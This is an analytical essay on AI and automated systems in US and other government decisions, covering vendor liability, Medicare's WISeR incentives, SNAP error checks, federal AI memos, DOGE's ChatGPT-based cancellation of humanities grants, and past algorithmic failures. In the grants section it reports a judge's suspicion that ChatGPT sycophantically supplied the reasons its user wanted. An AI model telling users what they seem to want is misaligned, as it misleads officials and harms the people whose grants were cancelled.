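The Constitution generally restrains governments, not companies. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, propose that courts hold AI vendors directly responsible for constitutional violations. They object that an agency can disclaim responsibility for a system it does not understand while the vendor is not accountable to anyone. They distinguish software that supplies the reasoning behind a decision from tools like word processors, which only help an official work.

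Courts treat a private party as a state actor when it performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, when the government compels its conduct, or when it acts jointly with the government. Each of these tests creates a problem for plaintiffs.

The public function test is narrow because it covers only work that governments have traditionally and exclusively done. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private operator of a city's public access television channels did not meet it. A vendor could argue that its work is writing software, which governments have never had a monopoly on, even though they have always decided who gets Medicaid. The compulsion test fits a vendor that codes what an agency orders, but in that case the agency seems to be the responsible party. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Court held that the state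 was not responsible for private nursing homes' decisions to move Medicaid patients, though it paid for the patients' care and regulated the homes. This suggests that public funding and regulation are not enough to make a vendor a state actor.

Joint action is more promising. Hagan said that TennCare and Deloitte jointly designed the rules for moving people's records into TEDS, the step at which Davis's family ended up in the wrong household. But she had the final say over the system, so Deloitte could argue that it only advised. In Michigan, claims against two vendors of the unemployment software survived for years under existing doctrine.

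One practical advantage of the proposal is that private companies often cannot claim qualified immunity, which protected the Michigan officials because the law was unclear. Vendors would probably respond by charging more or asking the state to cover their losses, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost. The proposal could still be worthwhile if it led vendors to test their software before launch.

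### Medicare's WISeR program

In Tennessee the vendor earned more when the state ordered more work, while some companies in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, now earn money when they refuse care. They do so under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run for six years. The companies use AI to review requests for treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

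The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the payment in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. For each refusal that qualifies, it amounts to

payment = S × D × r × q

S is the spending avoided. For a request made before treatment, it is the region's average Medicare spending on that item, and for a claim made after treatment, it is what Medicare would have paid. D is the factor left after a discount, r is the company's share, and q adjusts for accuracy and speed. CMS's document gives no values for D, r or q. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, alleges that companies can collect up to 20% of the savings, according to Mondaq (2026).

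Suppose that r is 20%, D and q are both 1, and the item costs $10,000. The company earns $2,000 if it refuses and nothing if it approves. It loses the $2,000 if the doctor resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, a rule that Mondaq's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs* describes, or if an appeal succeeds. If x is the chance that a refusal stands and k is the company's cost of dealing with resubmissions, a wrongful refusal still pays when

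x × $2,000 > k

If half of the doctors give up and k is $200, a wrongful refusal earns the company $1,000 on average. Taking back the payment removes the gain from the refusals that fail but adds no penalty. The penalty has to come from a lower q, which also reduces the company's other payments. If a company makes 1,000 correct refusals and 100 wrongful ones, the wrongful ones add about $100,000 to its $2 million. Cutting q by five points would cancel that gain. So the safeguard could work, depending on how often CMS audits decisions and how steeply it lowers q. CMS can also expel a company for poor performance.

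A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician each time. Requiring review only for refusals is sensible because it puts staff time where a mistake would hurt the patient. But the clinician works for a company that profits from refusing, and could simply accept what the software suggests. CMS could check for this by publishing how often clinicians overrule the software.

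The incentive also raises a due process question. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court let private insurers choose the hearing officers for some Medicare disputes, partly because the government paid the claims and the insurers had no financial stake in refusing them. WISeR companies do have a financial stake in refusals. The government could answer that they make only the first decision and that patients keep their ordinary appeal rights. But the formal appeal comes after a claim is denied, so a patient whose doctor will not operate without approval may never have a denied claim to appeal.

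CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) justifies the program by arguing that Medicare rewards doctors for doing too much because it pays them for each service. After CMS began requiring prior approval for five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. An evaluation of a similar rule for non-emergency ambulance trips found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. These results support prior authorisation, but they provide little evidence on whether reviewers should be paid from the savings. A flat fee per review would keep the check on doctors without giving the company a financial reason to refuse.

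Reports on WISeR's results are mostly allegations. EFF says approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92% in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose. The comparison is weak. CMS picked WISeR's treatments because it suspected waste in them, while the private plans require approval for a wider range of services. The share of refusals that companies or appeal bodies later reverse would be more informative. CMS told applicants they would have to report resubmissions and reversals, so it should have the figures. EFF requested records about the program under the Freedom of Information Act in January 2026 and sued on March 25, saying CMS had not answered. The suit does not try to stop the program.

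### AI checks on food assistance

States have a different reason to deny people benefits. Under the 2025 federal law, a state whose error rate for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) is 6% or higher will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The state's share is 5% if its error rate is below 8%, 10% if the rate is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. Marketplace, drawing on an article for Proof News, reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI that scans applications for possible mistakes before benefits go out.

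Michigan, whose error rate was nearly 10%, is one of them. A state official told legislators in March that an AI tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. The tool flagged more than $150,000 of potential errors in about 1,500 of those cases, or about $100 a case. The official's figures do not show how many of the potential errors were real, or how many were underpayments. The ACLU of Michigan has asked for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English.

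This matters because the government's error rate counts only overpayments and underpayments to people who receive benefits. Wrongful refusals go into a separate measure, which does not affect what the state owes.

Suppose a state pays 100,000 households $200 a month each, or $240 million a year. Among them, 10,000 have irregular incomes, and mistakes in their payments come to $800,000 a month. The other 90,000 account for $1.2 million. The error rate is 10%, so the state owes 15% of the benefits, or $36 million a year. It could bring the rate down in two ways:

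| | Error rate | Benefits paid in a year | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | $240 million | $36 million |
| Correct half of the mistakes in the irregular group | 8% | $240 million | $24 million |
| Drop half of the irregular households for missing paperwork | 8.4% | $228 million | $22.8 million |

Dropping 5,000 households would save the state slightly more than paying them correctly, even if all were eligible. This does not mean that Michigan's tool is dropping eligible households, and a tool that only corrected payment amounts would help recipients too. But a state could not tell from the official error rate alone which kind of tool it had. It would also need to recheck a random sample of refused applications, including those that applicants abandoned after being asked for more documents.

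### Which terms the government requires

The White House budget office set the federal rules for buying AI in memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025. It applies to solicitations issued from about October 2025 and to contracts that agencies renew after that. Its main terms are these:

| Subject | What the contract must provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Audit access | The agency can test and monitor the system while it uses it | Access for outsiders |
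| Data ownership | Clear ownership rights, and no training of commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its consent | A rule that the public owns the model |
| Explanation | The vendor supports the testing and risk checks that high-impact uses require | An explanation for the person affected |
| Updates | The vendor tells the agency before adding new AI features | Notice to the public |
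| Exit | Transfer of knowledge, portable data and models, and clear pricing | Staff at the agency who could take over |

These terms address much of what Mulligan and Bamberger feared about updates and lock-in, but they are promises between an agency and its vendor, so someone who loses a benefit cannot enforce them. The memo also doesn't bind states, so it would not have helped Davis or Caudill. It may not cover WISeR either, which CMS set up through applications and describes as an alternative to "the traditional acquisition-based approach".

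A further memo from December 2025, M-26-04, adds contract terms for language models, largely about political neutrality, and directs agencies to collect basic documentation from vendors. The executive order behind it tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) where practicable.

Vendors have reasonable grounds for keeping some things confidential. A competitor could copy a model it can inspect, and a dishonest claimant who knew what triggers a fraud check could avoid it. These reasons justify limiting publication, but not inspection by the agency, an independent auditor or a court under a confidentiality order. Neither reason justifies keeping the rules secret, because TennCare's eligibility rules are public law and WISeR companies are supposed to apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria. Federal regulations already require states to own software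 that they develop with federal money. The vendors' argument is strongest for the inner workings of a commercial model, but a vendor could still publish how often its decisions turn out to be wrong without revealing anything a competitor could copy.

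## Language models in US federal decisions and rules

An official with a general-purpose chatbot can start sorting people's files the same day, without a specification, a tender or a test, whereas Tennessee waited three years for its vendor to deliver a working eligibility system. In March 2025, two officials used ChatGPT this way to help choose which federal humanities grants to cancel. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge McMahon reconstructed what they did from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

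### The grants and the staff spreadsheet

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, museum exhibitions and similar work. Outside experts review each application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, and in those cases the recipients had broken the terms.

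In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and some other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) used a spreadsheet to rate each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable.

On March 12 the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or evaluated a humanities project before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

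Wolfson sent them the staff spreadsheet the next day. They read each project's short description, the grant amount and how much the agency still had to pay. Cavanaugh testified that they did not look at the applications or the projects' websites.

### A yes-or-no question about DEI

Fox then went back to the grants that staff had rated "not applicable" to find more that DOGE could cancel. He gave ChatGPT the grant descriptions with a standard prompt that began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

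The prompt's wording made mistakes likely. Any connection, however slight, meets the test "relate at all". A limit of 120 characters leaves room for about twenty words. Language models also generate text from beginning to end, so a model that has to start with "Yes." or "No." answers before it has written any explanation, and the explanation can only justify that answer.

One grant supported *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes and tagged the grant "#DEI", but its explanation restated the grant's description without identifying any connection to diversity.

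Another grant would have paid for discussions about Chinese American veterans. ChatGPT again answered yes, because the project recognised those veterans' contributions. It answered no for a similar project in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature, because "This initiative focuses on veterans".

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Language models tend to agree with their users, but she had no direct evidence that this had happened, and the prompt alone explains many of the results. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum because its description promised an "inclusive" experience. That is arguably the right answer to the question Fox asked, but it gives no useful information about the museum.

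Fox could have found the problem in an afternoon by comparing fifty of the answers with the applications. If staff had rated a grant "not applicable", a yes contradicted people who knew the project, and that should have been reason enough to check.

### How the answers became decisions

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings. He sent the result to the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. McDonald replied on April 1 that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could point to any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

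Over the next three days DOGE sent cancellation notices to more than 1,400 recipients, from an address outside the NEH and with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher 2026) overstates ChatGPT's role by tying all of the cancellations to it. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled as DEI, and the lists behind that figure drew on the staff ratings as well as ChatGPT. DOGE cancelled the others because the previous administration had awarded them.

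The notices gave recipients almost nothing to contest. One version, effective the day it was dated, claimed that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that the recipient had materially failed to comply with its terms, but it identified no failure and did not mention DEI. It also said that "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notification process. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, could not have learned from such a letter why she had lost her $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft. She says the NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write it.

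DOGE had nevertheless kept a better audit trail than most of the agencies in the earlier cases. Its spreadsheets recorded the descriptions, the prompt, the answers and the explanations, but recipients saw them only by suing. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government allegedly refused to search DOGE's records. After the court ordered the full record in December 2025, the government produced about 3,700 more documents.

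### Three grounds, and not procedural due process

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the grant recipients on three grounds.

The first was authority. Congress gave power over these grants to the NEH's chair, who acts with the council's advice. No statute gives DOGE that power, and an executive order cannot create it. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE was purely advisory, which is hard to reconcile with two DOGE officials overruling the chair.

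The second was freedom of speech. NEH grants pay for scholars' own speech, and McMahon held that the government could not withdraw them because it disliked the viewpoint. The government may choose its own message and decide what kinds of activity to pay for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it stop family-planning projects from using federal money to counsel patients about abortion. McMahon distinguished *Rust* because Congress itself had written that restriction into the law. Congress had instead told the NEH to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture.

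This reasoning applies even to the plastics book, which expressed no view about DEI. McMahon relied on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a city had demoted a police officer because it wrongly believed he supported a particular candidate. The Supreme Court held that the city's motive was what mattered. DOGE's misclassifications therefore did not help the government. McMahon also held that cancelling grants because of their association with the Biden administration was political discrimination.

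The third ground was equal protection. Fox's search terms and many of ChatGPT's explanations sorted projects by race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT's explanation was that the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed under oath that this made the film DEI, because it was "focused on a singular race". The government must meet a very demanding test to justify a racial classification. McMahon found that its reasons, such as merit and saving money, would fail even the most lenient test.

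This third ground looks more open to challenge than the others. DOGE sorted projects by subject, not recipients by race, and a white historian can hold a grant to study Black history. An appeals court might want a fuller explanation of why sorting by subject should count as sorting by race.

McMahon did not rule on procedural due process grounds. Her equal protection ruling formally rests on the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, because that amendment has no equal protection clause, but it concerns DOGE's criteria and not the lack of a hearing. A hearing would have helped only some of the recipients. The plastics book's author could have shown that the book had nothing to do with DEI, but the Colfax film was about race, so a hearing would not have helped its makers. Similarly, Dutch parents under the old repayment rule could prove every fact in their favour and still lose. Better procedure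 would have made DOGE apply its test more accurately, but McMahon ruled that the test itself was unlawful.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform everyone who had received one, and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds. She did not order it to pay, so recipients who are still owed money may have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. In 2025 the Supreme Court suggested in two emergency orders that some challenges to cancelled grants belong in that court from the start. McMahon found that those orders did not govern this case because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and not on their grant agreements, but higher courts have not settled the question. Other district judges are also free to disagree with her.

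### Whose classifications were they?

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers without any meaningful review. She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of an official action, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the chatbot.

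The appeals court in the Michigan unemployment case had reasoned similarly when it refused to let officials escape liability by adopting new technology. McMahon's ruling goes a little further, because ChatGPT was a commercial product, and nobody at DOGE had built it or knew what it classified as DEI.

Her rule will be harder to use when the discrimination is less obvious. Suppose an agency asks a model to rank applications by the quality of their research plans, and the model consistently ranks those from tribal colleges lower without mentioning the colleges. Under her rule, officials who adopt the ranking make it their own. But without an explicit classification, plaintiffs generally have to prove that officials intended to discriminate, and these officials could truthfully say that they had not noticed. The NEH plaintiffs avoided this problem because the spreadsheet gave race as the reason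 and Fox agreed with it. An agency with a more careful prompt would leave less evidence of this kind, which Ascher points out is extremely rare.

### Memo M-25-21

On April 3, 2025, the day the last of the notices went out, the White House budget office issued M-25-21, its main memo on how agencies may use AI. It replaced a Biden administration memo from 2024. The new memo created the "high-impact" label for AI that is a principal basis for significant decisions. Agencies had a year to meet seven minimum requirements for such uses:

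- testing before deployment;
- a written impact assessment;
- continued monitoring;
- training for the staff who use the system;
- human oversight;
- a way for affected people to seek human review or appeal;
- feedback from users and the public.

An agency that cannot meet these requirements has to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The new memo also dropped the 2024 memo's requirement that agencies notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. This weakens the right to appeal, because the NEH recipients could hardly have asked for a review of ChatGPT's answers when nobody had told them it was involved.

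Most of the seven requirements would have exposed the problem with Fox's prompt. Even a brief test would have turned up the whaling museum. But the memo might not have applied, even if it had been in force. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and the government's lawyers argued that the answers had only informed the rationale. McMahon rejected that as a constitutional defence. Under the memo, though, an agency decides for itself whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, so it could use the same argument to take a system out of the high-impact category. The personnel office's advice of August 2026 has made that easier.

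### Plans to repeal and write rules with AI

Grant cancellations affect particular people, but agencies can also use language models to help change rules that apply to everybody. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy proposed using AI to cut regulations in November 2024. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that DOGE had built an AI tool to go through about 200,000 federal regulations and find those the law no longer required. A DOGE presentation set a target of eliminating half of the 200,000. The housing department had already used the tool to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks, and an employee there told the paper that the tool had misread some of the law. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

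In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft new rules. Officials told staff that the model could do most of the writing, and the department wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. The department's general counsel reportedly said that the rules only had to be good enough.

Neither plan removes the legal steps. An agency that repeals a rule usually has to publish the proposal, take comments and explain itself, just as it did when it adopted the rule. Lawyers call this explanation reasoned decision-making. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court took this to mean that an agency must examine the relevant data, give a satisfactory explanation and consider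 every important aspect of the problem.

That case was itself about a repeal by the Department of Transportation. The department's safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. When the agency learned that carmakers would mostly install belts that people could detach, it decided the rule would save few lives and repealed it. The Court ruled against the agency because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

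The airbag rule also shows a weakness in the test DOGE's tool applies, which is whether the law requires a rule. Congress had told the agency to set safety standards, but no statute specifically required airbags. The tool could therefore have correctly classified the rule as not required and marked it for repeal, but the agency would still have had to explain why the country was better off without it.

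The speed is another reason for doubt. If lawyers who knew the field had spent just two hours on each of the housing department's 1,083 sections, the work would have taken 27 of them the full two weeks. At the same rate, 100,000 repeals would take 100 lawyers a year. The government could afford that, but the plan would then save much less time than the presentation implied.

### When a generated reason is good enough

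Judges consider whether an agency's explanation gives its actual reasons and whether the evidence supports them, not who drafted it. Junior staff and contractors have always drafted rules for senior officials to sign, and a draft is not unlawful merely because a language model wrote it.

Suppose engineers at the Department of Transportation study crash data and conclude that a truck inspection rule prevents almost no accidents. They ask a model to write up the analysis, then check every figure and correct two. Officials read it and agree. That explanation should survive in court. Now suppose officials have already decided to repeal the rule and ask the model for the best available justification. The model might produce the same paragraphs, but the Supreme Court rejected an explanation of this second kind in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The government had said it wanted a citizenship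 question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, and the Court concluded that this reason was contrived.

Fox's column of rationales looks much more like the second case. He testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight" why a grant might relate to DEI, which amounts to asking for a justification. McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary, because the Supreme Court's emergency orders had left it unclear whether she could hear that claim.

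Two other failures are possible even when officials act in good faith. A model can cite a study that does not exist, in which case the agency has not examined the relevant data. It can also leave out an alternative, as the safety agency left out airbags. An official who reads only the draft is more likely to catch the false citation, because it is on the page. Finding a missing alternative takes someone who already knows the subject. Calo and Citron's argument applies here, since an agency that loses its experts loses the people who could notice the omission.

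Outsiders can tell an honest explanation from a contrived one only by seeing how the agency produced it. In the NEH case, the court held that the record for review includes everything the decision makers directly or indirectly considered, and the government had to disclose the prompt and the answers. But courts often let agencies withhold internal drafts and deliberations, so an agency might argue that it can also withhold the prompts it used for a new rule. Treating a prompt as a draft makes sense when the model only edits the wording of a paragraph, but much less sense when, as at the NEH, the prompt contains the test that decides the outcome.

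### Which uses critics accept

Ascher thinks that plans to hand regulatory decisions to language models will not work. He suggests that agencies instead use the models to review literature, set out competing views, look for weaknesses in a proposal and draft analyses, provided accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. If officials have no practical way to tell whether an output is accurate, the task may be unsuitable for a model.

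Asking a model to find weaknesses in a draft rule meets this condition easily. If it lists ten and seven are nonsense, an expert can discard those in a few minutes and use the other three. Searching existing rules for mistakes is similar. In 2023 the Administrative Conference, which had commissioned *Government by Algorithm*, recommended that agencies consider algorithmic tools for finding typographical errors, wrong cross-references and outdated or overlapping rules. It also recommended that they disclose how they used the tools. Such a tool only lists possible problems, so a wrong entry wastes only the time someone takes to look it up.

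Language models are often suggested for summarising public comments. Some proposals attract hundreds of thousands of comments, many of them identical form letters, which software can group reliably. Summarising is riskier, because an agency must respond to every significant point, and a summary could omit one that a single engineer raises in an appendix. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air pollution plan largely because the agency had not properly answered an objection about what would happen if some states dropped out.

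Suppose that the comments on a rule contain 30 significant points and a model's summary has a 95% chance of including each one. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

A second independent summary with the same accuracy would cut this to about 7%, but two runs of the same model will probably miss many of the same points. An agency could protect itself better by using the model to remove duplicates and having staff read everything that remains. If 200,000 comments contain 3,000 distinct ones that take ten minutes each, staff would need 500 hours to read them, or about three months for one person. That is a modest amount of work for a major rule, and staff would no longer depend on the model to decide which points matter.

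In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr defended machine learning by arguing that agencies could keep control even of automated rulemaking, because officials would have to state the goal precisely, as a mathematical quantity for the software to maximise. This argument offers less support for language models, because people can use them without stating a precise goal. Fox got an answer from ChatGPT without having to decide what DEI meant.

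## How the errors were found and corrected

The humanities scholars waited just over a year for their ruling, and people in most of the other cases waited longer. The table lists the cases in order of launch.

| Case | Kind of automation | Launch to first ruling or shutdown | Who exposed the fault | What forced the change | Remedy | What the agency did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado benefits | Rules engine | No ruling; first recorded fixes after 5 months | Caseworkers, a newspaper, the state auditor | No outside forum | Rules corrected one by one | Kept the software |
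| Houston teachers | Statistical score | About 6 years | Teachers' union | Federal court | Settlement | Stopped using the scores for dismissals |
| Idaho home care | Statistical formula | 4 years 8 months; an earlier order had blocked the cuts | Civil liberties lawyers, through the lawsuit | Federal court | Over $16 million in care restored | Considered another tool with a secret manual |
| Michigan fraud findings | Data matching and rules engine | 1 year 10 months | Staff and claimants' lawyers | Staff warnings, then a federal lawsuit | $20.8 million in refunds, later a $20 million settlement | State banned findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies |
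| Dutch childcare benefit | Risk score, with a harsh repayment rule | About 6 years | Data protection authority (use of nationality) | Highest administrative court | At least €30,000 per recognised parent | Fell behind on further damages |
| SyRI | Data matching and risk model | 5 to 6 years | Civil society groups | District court | Law held to breach the human rights convention | Stopped using it |
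| Arkansas home care | Rules engine | About 1 year | Recipients and a legal aid lawyer | State court | Formula barred until properly adopted | Adopted it again by emergency rule |
| Allegheny hotline | Risk score | No ruling; new version after 2 years 4 months | County review and outside researchers | No outside forum | None for families | Kept the tool |
| Robodebt | Data matching and rules engine | At most 6 months for one person; 3 years 2 months for everyone | Recipients, tribunal members, newspapers | Government legal advice and a court case | Refunds with interest, later A$475 million more | Closed the scheme |
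| Tennessee Medicaid | Rules engine | About 5 years | People who lost coverage, and their lawyers | Federal court | Liability ruling, then mediation | Kept the software |
| Amsterdam welfare | Risk score | Under 1 year | The city's own tests | City alderman | None needed | Went back to caseworkers |
| Humanities grants | Language model | 1 year 2 months | Plaintiffs, through court-ordered documents | Federal court | Order to withdraw the cancellations | Payment still in dispute |
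| Australian aged care | Written criteria and regression | About 1 year, to the Ombudsman's report | Applicants, senators, journalists | No binding order yet | New routes for review | Kept the ban on overrides |

Two of the quickest court rulings, in Arkansas and the grants case, didn't depend on how accurate the software was. The Arkansas plaintiffs challenged how the agency had adopted the formula, and the grants plaintiffs challenged who had the power to cancel a grant. The SyRI plaintiffs also won without proving an error, but they waited more than five years. How soon a court rules depends a lot on when someone with a lawyer sues.

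### Appeals, insiders and lawyers

Appeals usually fixed one case and left the rule in place. In the robodebt cases, the Michigan fraud appeals and Idaho's manual reviews, reviewers faulted the agencies' results more often than not, but the agencies kept their methods. Those reversal rates don't show how often the agencies were wrong overall, but any one of them would have justified checking a few hundred cases from people who hadn't appealed.

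The main exception is the Dutch Council of State's 2019 ruling on repayments, which applied to everybody because no higher court could overturn it.

In at least six cases, somebody inside government saw the problem before an outsider proved it. The insiders included Colorado's caseworkers, Michigan's policy lawyer, Idaho's analyst, the lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services and the acting chair of the humanities endowment. Most of them couldn't change the software or overrule the people using it. The Tennessee official who could correct the defective citations gave other work priority.

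Outsiders often had to sue or file a public-records request to get facts that the government already held. They sued in Idaho and in the grants case, and they filed a records request in Colorado. Amsterdam and Allegheny changed their tools without a lawsuit, and both had measured their own errors and shown outsiders their data.

Some governments automated again. Arkansas brought back the same formula, this time through a recognised rulemaking procedure. Australia launched the aged care algorithm about five years after it closed Robodebt, and passed a law authorising the calculation. These changes fixed the legal defects that had lost the governments their earlier cases, but they did not make the results more accurate. Michigan is the clearest example of a state that restricted the automation itself.

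### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The widest comparison of such cases comes from the Data Justice Lab, a research group. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated government systems that authorities had paused, cancelled or banned: 33 in North America, 21 in Europe including the UK, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half (32) were in policing and law, and 12 were in welfare and benefit fraud detection. The reasons overlap, so they add up to more than 61:

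| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |

The 19 legal actions include nine city ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were legal challenges, and eight of them succeeded. Courts therefore played a part in about one in six of these cancellations, but in most of the cases in the first table. The difference is probably due to how scholars choose their examples. A system challenged in court is much easier to write about than one an agency drops quietly, because a judgment sets out the facts in detail.

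Doubts about effectiveness are the most common reason for cancellation, but the timing of the cancellations makes this weaker evidence that agencies correct themselves well. Authorities stopped 30 of the 61 cases before full use, but 18 of those were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. Of the 31 they stopped after putting them into use, 17 had faced critical press coverage and 18 a government review or legal challenge.

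The sample has limits, some of which Redden and colleagues acknowledge. They did the research between February and September 2020 by asking experts and searching public sources, and they don't claim that the list is complete. Searching media reports made them more likely to find systems that journalists had already criticised. They counted only systems that governments gave up, which excludes software like Colorado's and Tennessee's that went wrong but stayed in use. Cancelling a system after a careful pilot can also be good management, as it was in Amsterdam.

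### The Post Office prosecutions

Criminal courts are a harder test, because defendants get far more protection than benefit claimants. In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software for its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran the branches. It secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* in Solicitors Journal.

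The law of evidence had just changed in the prosecution's favour. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 statute had allowed computer-produced documents only if the party relying on them showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the rule in 1997. From 2000, courts in England and Wales instead presumed that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant shows that it may not have been, the prosecution has to prove that it was. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change.

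A subpostmaster could hardly show that the software was faulty, because the Post Office and its supplier held the error records. The presumption that the software was working also confuses whether it usually works with whether a particular shortfall is real. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce monthly accounts, and the software invents a shortfall in one of every 1,000 accounts. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause 60 real ones, two-thirds of all shortfalls are false, even though the software gets 99.9% of the accounts right.

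The errors came to light much as they had in the benefit cases. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* dates the first exposure to Computer Weekly's 2009 report on seven subpostmasters, ten years after the launch. The Post Office spent more than £100 million resisting the subpostmasters' High Court case, which they could bring only because outside investors paid for it, according to Barrister Magazine's *Litigation Funding, PACCAR, and the Battle for Access to Justice*. The subpostmasters won in 2019. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once by statute, which no forum in the table had done. But the Department for Work and Pensions had itself prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and its reviews of those cases were still running in late July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster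 prosecutions reviews* (2026).

The ministry consulted in 2025 on whether to change the presumption. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as accounting results or fraud flags, but not evidence that a device only records, such as text messages. Applied to Robodebt, such a reform would cover the fortnightly average, which contained the error, but not the employer's annual total. The consultation closed in April 2025, and its web page still listed no outcome in September 2026.

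### Canada's register and visa letters

Redden and colleagues recommended public registers of government algorithms. Canada published a federal one in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. The systems belong to 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government, and about 86% are for the government's own employees. Almost a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses.

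One entry in the register covers Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers using 28 banks of personal information. The entry includes almost nothing about what officers do with a flag. A traveller whom officers keep stopping could learn from it that the tool exists, but not whether the tool had matched her to somebody else or how to correct the match. The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, an Excel-based tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to summarise visa files. The immigration department maintains that Chinook isn't AI. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability".

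The study examined the text of the register, not how people use it. An entry could still help indirectly, by telling a lawyer or journalist which records to request. This works only if agencies list the tools that people complain about, such as Chinook, which immigration lawyers had complained about.

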